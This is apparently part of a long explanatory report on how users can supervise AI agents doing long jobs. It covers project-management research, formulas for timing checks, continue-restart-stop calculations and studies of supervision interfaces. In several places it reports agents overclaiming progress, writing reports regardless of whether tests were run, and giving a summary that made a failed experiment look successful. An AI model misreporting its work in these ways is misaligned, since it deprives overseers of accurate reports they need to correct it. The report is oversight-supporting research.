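Long before AI agents existed, clients had to judge work they often couldn't do themselves. Someone who commissions a house or a computer system has to decide from reports and half-finished results whether to keep paying the contractor. Most research on this covers software and engineering projects that employed many people for months or years. The findings about unfinished work apply fairly directly to agents, though those about people's motives mostly don't.

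### Why projects stay "90% done"

Large projects often reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and finish after roughly twice the planned time. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a computer-chip project, which it calls Rattlesnake, that followed a similar path. At the end of the planned 34 weeks, the team had apparently completed 79% of the work, but tests of two successive prototypes revealed major problems, and the team didn't finish until week 81.

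*Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) used a computer simulation of a NASA software project to look for the syndrome's cause. Managers underestimated the job and couldn't measure progress precisely because so little of it was visible, and these two problems together produced the syndrome. Either problem alone would probably do less harm, because managers with a good measure of progress would notice a low estimate early, and even a crude measure would be about right if the estimate were good.

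*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) explains that teams typically judge early progress by how much of the budget they have used, because nobody can tell whether a program is 40% or 50% complete. Their status reports then just repeat the original plan. NASA expected its satellite software to take 1,100 person-days, but it took 2,200. After 990 person-days, a report based on the original budget would have put the project at 90% complete (990 ÷ 1,100), although it had used only 45% of the effort it would eventually need (990 ÷ 2,200). The managers gradually recognised that the job was growing, so their actual reports may have been less wrong.

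Hidden mistakes can produce the same pattern even when a team counts finished work instead of money. In *The Rework Cycle* (1993), Kenneth Cooper, a consultant who analysed dozens of large projects, calls work with undetected errors "undiscovered rework". Teams count it as done until a later step or a test exposes the errors. If a share *q* of the work is right at each attempt, and the team redoes the rest equally well, the total work is 1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q* times the original job. At *q* = 0.2, that is five times the original job.

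If the catalogue agent gets 80% of products right at each attempt, it will need about 5,000 attempts to finish 4,000 products (4,000 ÷ 0.8). At 6 cents an attempt, that raises the cost from $240 to $300, not counting the cost of finding the errors. When the agent first reports 3,600 products finished, or 90%, only 2,880 of them (72% of the catalogue) are right. Similarly, in Cooper's simulations, an honest manager might report 90% when 75% or 80% of the work was really complete.

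Cooper also explains how progress can seem to stop. One client with 1,000 people on a project complained of a "lost year" in which reported progress stayed at about 70%. By Cooper's reconstruction, real progress rose from about 30% to 60% that year, but the team kept finding old errors, which cancelled out the new work in the reports. Similarly, if the catalogue run's row count stalls, the agent may still be making progress by correcting real faults in earlier products. The owner can check by looking at some of the products it has reopened.

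These figures come from models that Cooper's firm fitted to its clients' projects, and Cooper acknowledges that smoothly running projects rarely attract consultants.

### Why bad news travels slowly

People also hold back bad news, which psychologists call the mum effect. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested this effect in an experiment about troubled software projects. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws on 14 studies by its authors. In one, employees were less likely to report a problem if they felt responsible for it or thought they still had time to fix it. Some people also had good reason to fear the consequences. One interviewee repeatedly raised problems until managers took them out to lunch, thanked them and let them go.

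A whole group can benefit from staying silent about delays. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) is named after weekly meetings at a defence contractor, where all the team leaders hid their delays and hoped someone else would confess first. Whoever confessed would take the blame for moving the deadline, and everyone else would gain time.

Ford and Sterman simulated how hiding known errors could affect a chip project planned to last 39 weeks. If the teams in the early phases hid every error they knew about, the project took 15 weeks longer than if they hid none. The total work rose from 134% to 200% of the project's original scope, and errors remained in 6.8% of the finished work instead of less than 1%. Yet the project with hidden errors appeared to be ahead for most of the original schedule, so a client comparing the two would have preferred it during that time.

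In *Preventing Software Failure*, Jones describes testifying as an expert witness in lawsuits over failed software projects. In every case, many engineers and some managers had known about the problems months before the failure became evident, but the normal status reports did not alert senior managers or customers. Lawsuits are a skewed sample, because clients who learn about problems in time have less reason to sue.

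*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) describes a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It suggests that managers bias 60% of status reports on high-risk projects, and that they make things look better twice as often as they make them look worse. A client therefore can't correct for the bias by discounting every report by the same amount. Even an unbiased report can be wrong, because the manager may have misjudged the project.

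The 60% figure is closer to an informed estimate than to an audit of real reports. Seven years later, Keil, Smith and colleagues wrote in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014) that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens.

### Earned value

Project managers developed several ways to judge work without relying on the contractor's opinion. One of them, earned value, measures progress separately from spending. The client assigns each part of the job a share of the budget and credits that share when the part is finished. For the catalogue, each of the 4,000 products is worth 7.5 cents of the $300 budget.

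The table shows the method applied to the first evening, when the agent reported finishing 1,500 products at a cost of $90. In the last column, the owner has found that 400 of those products need redoing.

| Quantity | Formula | Agent's count (1,500) | After the owner's check (1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budget × share of work due by now | $100 | $100 |
| Earned value | Budget × share of work finished | $112.50 | $82.50 |
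| Actual cost | Money spent | $90 | $90 |
| Cost index | Earned value ÷ actual cost | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Schedule index | Earned value ÷ planned value | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| Forecast of final cost | Budget ÷ cost index | $240 | $327 |

A cost index below 1 means that each dollar spent has bought less than a dollar's worth of planned work. Based on the agent's count, the run is ahead of schedule and will finish $60 under budget, but the check shows that it is behind schedule and will finish $27 over budget.

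Both forecasts assume a constant cost per product, but many projects spend slowly at the start and end and faster in the middle. The schedule index also becomes useless near the end of a late project. Once the work is finished, earned value and planned value both equal the whole budget, so the index is 1 however late the project was.

A contractor can improve these figures without doing more work, for instance by claiming credit for half-finished parts or by giving easy early tasks a large share of the budget. If the plan set aside $100 for "designing the categories", an agent could earn a third of the budget in ten minutes.

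To limit overstated progress, SAP software can cap a task's reported completion until someone enters an actual finish date. A stricter rule gives no credit until the client accepts the work. This makes progress look too low unless the client divides the job into small parts, which is easy with 4,000 products but harder with a single import file. Measuring progress by elapsed time doesn't help. *Statusing Progress*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), points out that a task can use 80% of its time with only 10% of the work done.

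Cooper's clients compared using earned value to driving by the rear-view mirror, and Cooper criticised conventional methods for ignoring rework. Cooper's firm sold a competing way of analysing projects, but the catalogue example supports the criticism. Both columns use the same formulas, and the forecast changed only because the owner looked at the products.

### Milestones that require a passed test

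A client can also refuse to count a milestone until the result passes a test. For example, the milestone "import file written" would become "import file loads into the new shop and shows the right prices". A test like this exposed Rattlesnake's problems, but only after the deadline.

Testing earlier can save money. One of Cooper's clients had encouraged its teams to finish most of their work before testing the parts together, and it repeatedly missed its announced release dates. After it did much more of the testing earlier, it spent more on tests but significantly less time and money overall, and its release dates became more dependable. Cooper gives no figures for this case, and the firm had recommended the change.

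Earlier testing helps less when most of the work is bad. In Cooper's simulations, it then sends work back sooner to people who are likely to get it wrong again, so it is better to improve how they work first. If seven of the first ten lamps have the wrong height, the shop owner should find out how the agent is getting the heights before asking it to correct them.

Teams under pressure can also pass a milestone without finishing the work it is meant to mark. At one manufacturer that Ford and Sterman studied, a manager admitted that the company often put parts from an early prototype into a later one because it had to move quickly. Engineers there also postponed their analysis of how parts might fail, or did it less thoroughly.

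Even an honestly run test may check the wrong thing. Ford and Sterman note that a product can fully meet its specification and still not be what customers need, because testing can't uncover some mistakes made in defining the product. For example, a file might load perfectly even though its mug colours have been merged.

### Paying in stages

Stage gates divide a project's funding into parts, and the client releases each part only after reviewing the previous stage. This limits the loss if the project fails and gives the client regular chances to stop it.

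Keil and colleagues studied a US state government that could not pay out any money for computer projects above a certain size unless an oversight board had certified them. Of the nine projects the researchers chose, the board rated eight green, meaning routine, and one yellow, but interviews uncovered misreporting on some of them. The threat of losing money may give people a reason to hide problems. The study doesn't show whether the certification requirement saved the state money, because it had no comparable projects without the requirement.

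A contractor can also do the easy or showy parts first so that early reviews go well. The catalogue agent might start with the products that have complete supplier pages, and the owner would then release the second day's money based on the easiest third of the work.

Gates also fail when the client has too much to lose by stopping the work. NASA had to accept its satellite software 90 days before launch and would tolerate no serious delay. As the date approached, managers were willing to spend almost any amount to meet it, and they hired heavily. A shop owner who has promised customers that the new shop will open on Monday may find it just as hard to refuse to spend another $50.

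### Independent review

If neither the contractor nor the client can be relied on to judge the work, the client can pay an outsider to do it. But auditing sometimes backfired in the state government. Keil and colleagues carried out 118 interviews with 95 people and found that some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and unhelpful, so they became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which led to more misreporting.

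The researchers had no unaudited projects to compare, so they couldn't tell whether auditing increased misreporting overall. But *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009), a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found that people were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important or lacking in controls. Some control may therefore be better than none, even if aggressive auditing can make misreporting worse.

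A good review also doesn't help if the client ignores it. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health-insurance website, failed at its launch in October 2013. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an outside consulting firm had clearly warned of many of the problems that March, and senior White House officials reportedly heard about its findings in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track.

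The same researchers found that people pay less attention to bad news from someone they consider less credible, or from someone without an official role such as auditor. The shop owner might therefore ignore a part-time assistant who says the blue mugs have disappeared, even though the assistant could easily be right.

### What changes when the contractor is an agent

The 90% syndrome doesn't require dishonesty, so it can affect agents as easily as people. An agent's errors can also build up much faster than a person's. Cooper found that design teams typically took between a quarter and three-quarters of the planned schedule to discover an error. In a three-day run, that would be 18 to 54 hours. At 55 products an hour, the agent could repeat a mistake in about 1,000 to 3,000 products before anyone noticed.

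The mum effect applies less well to agents. An agent has no career to protect and no colleagues to blame, so remedies such as anonymous reporting or a more trusting workplace have no obvious equivalent. But its training may have rewarded answers that please, and agents do overclaim. Whatever the cause, the owner gets an overly cheerful report and can respond as a client would, by inspecting the work instead of guessing at the motive.

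Independent review may even work better with agents than with people, because the owner can inspect everything an agent produces without offending anyone. In the state government, the cycle of distrust began with people who resented being audited.

Agents are also much cheaper to stop and copy. A building crew costs money while it waits for an inspection, and may leave for another job. The owner can pause the agent overnight, copy the file and try importing the copy without risking the original. They could also process the same 50 products in three separate runs, which would cost about $9 at 6 cents per product per run. Products whose results differ between runs would deserve a closer look. Matching results would be weaker evidence that a product is correct than differing results are that something is wrong, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

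An owner who pays by the token lacks one protection that clients often have. A freelancer who agrees to rebuild the catalogue for a fixed price has to redo bad work at their own expense, whereas the owner pays for both the agent's mistakes and their correction.

Documentation is also weaker evidence when an agent writes it. When a person had to write every page, a detailed test report at least showed that someone had spent time on it. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an agent can write a 10,000-word report for about 50 cents, whether or not it ran the tests.

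## When should a user check, continue, restart or stop?

The shop owner can't rely on the agent's reports, so they have to look at the products themselves. Each check takes time away from the shop, but an unnoticed mistake keeps spreading. The best time for the next check depends on how long a check takes and how much damage a mistake could do before then.

### What a check partway through saves

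In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and editing an image. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants usually confirmed that there was an error, read the record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step, and corrected the agent. Then they waited while it redid everything from that step onwards.

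The researchers turned this pattern into a model for scheduling checks. Each step of a run has its own chance of being right, and a wrong step spoils all the later ones until the user fixes it. If a check finds no problem, the user never has to review the earlier steps again. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is then:

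T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × R(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × (diagnose + correct + redo + R(*m* − 1))

R(*k*) is the shortest expected time from a verified step *k* to the end, and the sum covers the steps since the last check. The calculation works backwards from the final step to find the schedule that minimises total time, including time spent waiting for the agent. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps were right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they were right 99% of the time.

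To test the model, the researchers had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once checking only at the end and once also checking when the model recommended it. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and redoing. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

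The 13.5% figure probably overstates the average saving, because the comparison seems to cover only runs with a planted error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and extra checks would only have slowed those down. In the model, a check always reveals an existing error, but participants in the first study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials.

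The catalogue differs from these tasks in two ways. The owner doesn't sit waiting for the agent, so an hour of redone work matters less to them than an hour of their own time. And many of the agent's errors don't spread, since a wrong height for one lamp doesn't affect the next. The model is a much better fit for decisions such as the choice of categories, because thousands of later rows depend on them.

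### How far apart should checks be?

Zhou and colleagues' model needs an error rate and several timings for each step, which the shop owner doesn't have. A cruder rule needs only three numbers, but it is an illustration that nobody has tested on people supervising agents.

Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, the agent makes a serious error every *M* minutes on average, and each check has a chance *q* of catching an error that is there. If the owner checks every *T* minutes, checking costs *c*/*T* for each minute the agent runs. An error typically occurs halfway between two checks, so *T*/2 minutes pass before the owner has a chance to catch it. On average they miss it 1/*q* − 1 times, and each miss adds another *T* minutes. An error therefore spoils *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) minutes of work on average, and the total cost per minute of running is:

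*c*/*T* + *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)/*M*

Checking less often reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(*cM* ÷ (1/*q* − 1/2))

If each check takes five minutes and an error occurs every 600 minutes, the owner should check every 77 minutes, provided that checks catch every error. If checks catch only 40% of errors, about the share of silent defects that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the interval falls to 39 minutes. Over a 12-hour day, checking then takes about an hour and a half instead of 45 minutes.

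The rule comes from a much older one for computers that crash. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) worked out how often a computer should save its work so that a failure wouldn't send a job back to the beginning. The interval between saves should be √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). For one IBM installation that took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours, the interval was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the formula ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

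When checks never miss an error (*q* = 1), the owner's rule becomes Young's formula. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while a hidden error spoils the work done from then until the next check. Both losses average half an interval. Young's formula has no equivalent of *q* because Young assumed that people notice a failure at once.

*When the error's starting point is unknown*

The owner may not be able to tell when an error began, and may have to ask the agent to redo everything since the last good check. Each error then wastes a whole interval of work, and the best interval between perfect checks falls to √(*cM*), or 55 minutes.

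Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a rule of this kind for agents and tested it with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check used slightly fewer resources than a step. Their calculation, fixed in advance, favoured checking every four steps. On 100 new chains, this schedule used the fewest resources of those that met their reliability target, and it failed once. However, a program did the checking and never missed an error, which is very different from the shop owner's situation.

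*When checks miss the same error every time*

The rule's weakest assumption is that repeated checks are independent, so that an error missed at noon still has a 40% chance of being caught at one o'clock. This assumption is weak because people often repeat the same kind of check. For example, opening more single-colour products would never reveal the merged mugs.

In the extreme case, the owner catches 40% of errors at the first check and can never catch the other 60%, however often they check. Catchable errors arrive every 1,500 minutes (600 ÷ 0.4), so the best interval is √(2 × 5 × 1,500), or 122 minutes. A 40% catch rate can therefore justify checking every 39 minutes or every two hours, depending on whether a second check can find what the first one missed. Changing what they look at each time would help the owner more than repeating the same check more often.

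*Whose minutes count*

The formula also values a minute of the owner's time the same as a minute of the agent's. At $300 for three days, the agent costs about 7 cents a minute. If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, or 33 cents a minute, each minute of checking costs as much as 4.8 minutes of running. Multiplying *c* by 4.8 lengthens the two original intervals from 77 and 39 minutes to about 170 and 85. An approaching launch date would shorten them again, because the owner would then lose more than the price of the tokens when running time is lost.

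The owner can only guess at most of these numbers, but the rule still works with rough estimates. Checking twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, increases the overall loss by only a quarter.

*Checking early, and leaving the agent overnight*

Evenly spaced checks make sense if errors are equally likely throughout a run, but serious ones may come early. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted an agent from saved points along 47 failed attempts at fixing software, to see how its chance of success changed from step to step. The largest drop in that chance typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent had usually adopted a wrong diagnosis while it was still reading files. Together with the savings that Zhou and colleagues found for early errors,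 this is a good reason to check the first 20 or 30 products closely before settling into a regular interval.

The owner also has to decide whether to let the agent run while they sleep. With an error every 600 minutes on average, the chance of at least one in an eight-hour night is about 55%. But even if the first error spoils everything after it, an average of about 330 of the 480 minutes would still produce good work. Letting the agent continue overnight is reasonable if the owner can identify and undo the bad part in the morning. It would be too risky if the agent were emailing suppliers or changing prices in the live shop.

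### Continuing, restarting and stopping

Suppose the catalogue run has cost $200 when a check reveals that the file won't load. A finished catalogue is worth $500 to the owner. Continuing would cost another $150 and have a 40% chance of working. Restarting would cost $250 and have a 70% chance.

The expected value of an option is its average result if the owner could face the same choice many times.

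| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.4 × $500 − $150 | $50 |
| Restart | 0.7 × $500 − $250 | $100 |
| Stop | No further cost or benefit | $0 |

Restarting is best on average. The table leaves out the $200 already spent because subtracting it from every row would not change the order. Both ways of carrying on would exceed the original $300 budget, but that alone is no reason to refuse if the owner can afford to lose the extra money. If losing another $250 would hurt the business, the owner might reasonably prefer an option with a smaller possible loss, even if its average is lower.

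The choice between continuing and restarting depends heavily on the estimates. If continuing had a 60% chance of working, it would be worth $150 and would beat restarting. If restarting had only a 60% chance, both options would be worth $50. The agent's own confidence is a poor source for these numbers, since it was far too high in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. An owner who accepted a 75% forecast would value continuing at $225, but it would be worth nothing if the true chance were 30%. Agents also tend to underestimate costs. If finishing cost $200 instead of $150, continuing would be worth nothing at the original 40% chance.

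The owner might try one option and, if it fails, try the other. Continuing first appears to be worth $110, because if it fails, which has a 60% chance, the owner can still restart, an option worth $100. But the failure may also be a sign that the job is hard. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues found in *Continue or Restart?* (2026) that repeated attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way, based on 147,002 recorded attempts at repairing software. If a failed continuation lowered the restart's chance of success from 70% to below about 67%, restarting immediately would be better.

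Stopping is best when no other option is worth its remaining cost. If the catalogue were worth only $300, continuing would have an expected value of −$30 and restarting −$40. Stopping can also be best when the unfinished work is useful. Suppose the owner keeps the unfinished file whatever happens and could pass it to a freelancer. If the file were worth more than about $143 as it stands, stopping would be better than continuing or restarting, even if the finished catalogue were worth $500.

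### When is a review worth paying for?

Before choosing, the owner could spend $30 on a review, for instance by paying a freelancer to find out why the file won't load. Suppose the review shows for certain whether continuing will work. There is a 40% chance that it will, in which case continuing is worth $350 ($500 − $150). Otherwise, the owner restarts, which is worth $100. The expected value of reviewing first is 0.4 × $350 + 0.6 × $100 − $30 = $170, which is $70 more than restarting without a review.

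The review is useful because it could change the owner's decision. The next table shows how the review's value depends on the initial chance that continuing will work. Restarting is worth $100 throughout.

| Chance that continuing works | Continue without a review | Review first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$100 | $95 | Restart |
| 20% | −$50 | $120 | Review |
| 40% | $50 | $170 | Review |
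| 50% | $100 | $195 | Review |
| 60% | $150 | $220 | Review |
| 90% | $300 | $295 | Continue |

The review is worth buying whenever the chance is between 12% and 88%, so the owner doesn't need a precise estimate to decide. It adds the most value at 50%, where the owner is least sure whether to continue or restart. It can be worth buying even when the run seems worth abandoning. With a $300 catalogue, buying the review and continuing only if the result is good has an expected value of $30, which is better than stopping at once.

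But reviews can miss problems. Suppose this one always approves a sound run but catches only 40% of unsound ones. It would approve 76% of runs, and only about 53% of those would succeed. Paying for the review and following its advice would be worth $80, so the owner would do better to restart without it. At this price, the reviewer has to catch more than about 53% of unsound runs to be worth hiring. The owner may not know enough to judge whether the reviewer is that good. A direct test, such as loading 50 products into a trial shop, avoids some of this uncertainty.

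### What happens when agents restart

Studies of coding agents disagree about whether restarting helps, mainly because they restarted different kinds of runs. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed their recorded attempts to test what would have happened if the agent had restarted after 20,000 tokens within the same total budget. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of agents, budgets and restart rules they tried, and seven of the other eight were ties. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% when the least promising half of runs were restarted.

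Restarts did badly partly because they repeated the early exploration and had less budget left. The researchers also couldn't tell which runs to restart. At 20,000 tokens, none of their prediction methods separated successful from failed attempts at the same task better than chance, although about 88% of runs in the main collection had already run tests.

Shen and colleagues restarted only runs that they knew had failed. They chose 30 in which, at some point, starting over looked clearly better than continuing, and reran the agent from the beginning eight times for each. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing from those points. But finding the right point took an average of 331 partial reruns per failed run, so no user could do this in practice.

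Simpler ways of choosing when to restart did not help. Restarting at the first mistake an AI judge identified would have lowered the overall chance of success by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the judge. The newest judges also reported a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. Restarting every run after ten steps would have lowered the chance of success by 7 points.

These results suggest that a restart can rescue a failing run, but an untidy trace is weak evidence of failure. A file that still won't load after several repairs is much stronger evidence. The studies tested models weaker than today's best on software tasks, without human advice.

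*Early and late interruptions*

Restarting also becomes less worthwhile as a run goes on, because there is more work to repeat. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that interrupted an agent with temporary faults, such as a tool that failed to respond. Including the energy used in failed runs, restarting used 22% less energy per success than continuing after early faults, while continuing used 24% less than restarting after late faults.

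In a simple version of their model, restarting uses less energy per success when

*S*/*E* < *p*(restart)/*p*(continue) − 1

Here *S* is the energy already used, *E* is the energy of a complete run, and each *p* is a chance of success. If restarting succeeds 90% of the time and continuing 75%, restarting is better by this measure only during the first fifth of the run. The measure includes the energy used before the fault because it suits a developer setting a policy for thousands of runs. For someone deciding about a single run, the energy already used matters only as a guide to how much work a restart would repeat.

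*Going back part of the way*

The owner can also return to an earlier point instead of the beginning. In Panigrahy and colleagues' main tests, repeating only the interrupted part of the conversation used the least energy per success after both early and late tool failures. *AgentRewind* (2026) tested a similar approach on agents that had gone wrong on their own. Once an agent was stuck, continuing from its current state soon stopped helping, and returning to an earlier state worked better than either continuing or restarting with lessons from the failed attempt. In the catalogue example, the owner could go back to Tuesday morning's copy of the file, from before the agent changed how it handled sizes, but only if they had kept dated copies.

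A user who restarts an agent also has to decide what to keep. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models how a failed attempt can harm later ones if it stays in the agent's context. In its example, a clean attempt, with no earlier failure in context, succeeds 76.1% of the time, but an attempt with an earlier failure in context succeeds only 11.3% of the time. Three clean attempts would produce at least one success 98.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% if the failures stayed in context. The calculation treats clean attempts as independent, so it overestimates the chance of success on tasks like those Srinivasan and colleagues studied, where attempts tended to succeed or fail together.

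However, discarding everything wastes good work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) found that a written summary of the failed attempt could keep the new agent following the old reasoning. Its solution was to give the new agent the old edits, marked as unverified, to inspect, apply or remove. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits reached only 66.8%. The shop owner could similarly give a new run the old spreadsheet, labelled as unchecked, without the old conversation.

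### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) offers a general theory of this choice. An agent should repair its plan when the damage is shallow, make a new plan when the damage is deep, and give up when even making a new plan isn't worthwhile. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. Tewari derives the results mathematically and checks the proofs by computer, but reports no new experiments on agents.

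A broken step does more damage when more of the work depends on it. If one randomly chosen step out of *n* breaks, the average number of steps to recheck is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. For ten steps, the average is 1 if they are all independent and 5.5 if each step after the first depends on the one before. A bad lamp description is therefore worth repairing, while a bad set of categories may justify starting again. The count is a worst case, because a good replacement for the broken step can leave the later steps intact.

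In the theory, changing a plan that other people rely on also has a cost. Suppose repairing the catalogue would leave the owner $40 worse off than rebuilding it, after allowing for cost and quality. But rebuilding would change 400 more product codes, and the staff have already printed labels. Repair is the better choice if each changed code costs the shop more than 10 cents.

Tewari concludes that diagnosing the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision, which is also what the owner's table implies about reviews. If a certain kind of failure has nearly always ruined the whole plan, and a new plan is worth having, the agent should replan without a diagnosis.

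Repairs can also accumulate. In Tewari's model, each one makes the plan a little harder to work with, so an owner who was right to patch the first three problems may be right to rebuild at the fourth, even if that problem is no worse than the others. This assumes that every repair adds complications, but a careful one can leave the plan simpler. In the catalogue, a growing list of exceptions, such as "use the old categories for lamps but not for lampshades", would be a sign that the owner should consider rebuilding.

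## Which checkpoint and report designs help?

Even a well-timed check won't help if it shows the owner the wrong information. Researchers have built several interfaces to make agents easier to supervise, but they have mostly tested how fast people find information and how the tools feel to use. Few have tested whether people catch more mistakes, and the largest experiment with ordinary users had discouraging results.

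### Editing the plan before the run

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the Microsoft agent that people used to order pizza and look up aquarium ticket prices in the studies of missed errors. Before starting, the agent lists its planned steps, and the user can edit them, accept them or request a new plan. During the run, the user can pause the agent or take over its browser. The agent needs the user's approval before any action that its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second model determines whether approval is needed.

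To test the value of human help, the researchers had another model play the user on 162 questions that could require web searches, files or code. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from the simulated user, which had a person's plan for solving each question. But the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so better planning explains only part of the gain. The shop owner couldn't give the agent this kind of help with the import file.

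Real users liked the plans. In a study of 12 people familiar with agents, at least seven edited a plan before the run, mostly to add personal preferences, and ten changed the plan during the run, with mixed success. These seem to be the same 12 people as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, where most attempts at the aquarium task failed, so being able to edit the plan evidently didn't prevent those failures.

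*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets users edit an agent's results as well as its plans. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the user, and the user can correct a step's output before the next one begins. Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat agent on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3), but no easier to use and no more useful. With Cocoa, they spent 33.6% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54.1% with the chat agent, and spent more of the session editing output. Nobody scored the results for errors, so the study doesn't show whether people checked more efficiently or just checked less.

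*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the shop owner's situation. An agent handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and choosing a travel itinerary, for 248 crowd workers. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent during the run, do both or do neither. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed plan and 81–97% trusted each perfect one. Letting people edit didn't make their trust more accurate, and it raised mental demand and frustration. It also slightly lowered the plans' average quality, because people improved one flawed plan but damaged the perfect ones.

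Correcting the agent during the run did raise success from 3–6% to 22–23% on one task, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The plan for that task was already perfect, so editing it could not have prevented the mistake. For the catalogue, this is a reason to spend more time on the first 20 finished products than on refining the agent's plan.

### Finding things in a long record

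*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) replaces an agent's ordinary dashboard with a timeline, file previews and a feed that separates reasoning from actions. Eight participants answered questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what it had produced. With the new interface, they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, though one score of 50% with the ordinary dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

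Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a larger improvement with VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's record as a tree. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered 95% of questions correctly using VibeTrace, compared with 76% using the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. Some questions involved locating an error or explaining its cause.

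Both studies gave participants questions that specified what to look for, and AgentGUI's testers also got hints about where to find it. A clearer record would help the shop owner check whether the mugs' colours are still separate, but they would first have to think of checking, and the record might never prompt them to do so.

VibeTrace also lets users return to an earlier step, correct the agent there and keep the work that came before. Eight expert users liked the system, but the controlled test covered only reading the record, not steering the agent. In a separate test, the system learned from corrections on earlier tasks and then solved 68% of new tasks, compared with 65% without this learning. Those corrections came from a program with prior information about which attempts had failed, and the shop owner has no such program.

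*Returning to a run after hours away*

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All needed at least half an hour to understand a typical run afterwards, and three needed two hours or more. One discovered by accident that the agent had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000.

The team then built Atlas, which draws a run as a tree that includes the options the agent considered and dropped. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs averaged 84 minutes. Participants rated Atlas higher for showing what the agent had decided and why (a median of 6.0, against 3.8 for the chat window), and they rated their workload lower with Atlas (8.8, against 12.0, on a 20-point scale). The chat window also contained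 the dropped options, but people struggled to find them in the text.

All of these gains are self-reported, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that verification improved. This matters because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace made people more confident without helping them reject more wrong answers. In one encouraging anecdote from a week of everyday use, a participant learned from the tree that an agent had never obtained the data for an experiment, although the chat summary had made the experiment seem successful.

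| Design | Who tested it | What researchers measured | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magentic-UI*: editable plan | A simulated user; 12 people familiar with agents | 52% of questions right with a knowledgeable simulated user, 30% without | Easy to use |
| *Cocoa*: editable plan and results | 16 researchers | Less time inspecting output | Easier to steer, no more useful |
| *Plan-Then-Execute*: editable plan | 248 crowd workers | Slightly worse plans, no better judgement of them | More mental demand and frustration |
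| *AgentGUI*: visual record | 8 people | 38% faster, 93% accuracy instead of 80% | Lower workload |
| VibeTrace: visual record | 20 users of coding agents | 56% faster, 95% accuracy instead of 76% | Easy to use (8 experts) |
| *Atlas*: tree of decisions | 14 researchers | No measure of accuracy | Clearer decisions, lower workload |

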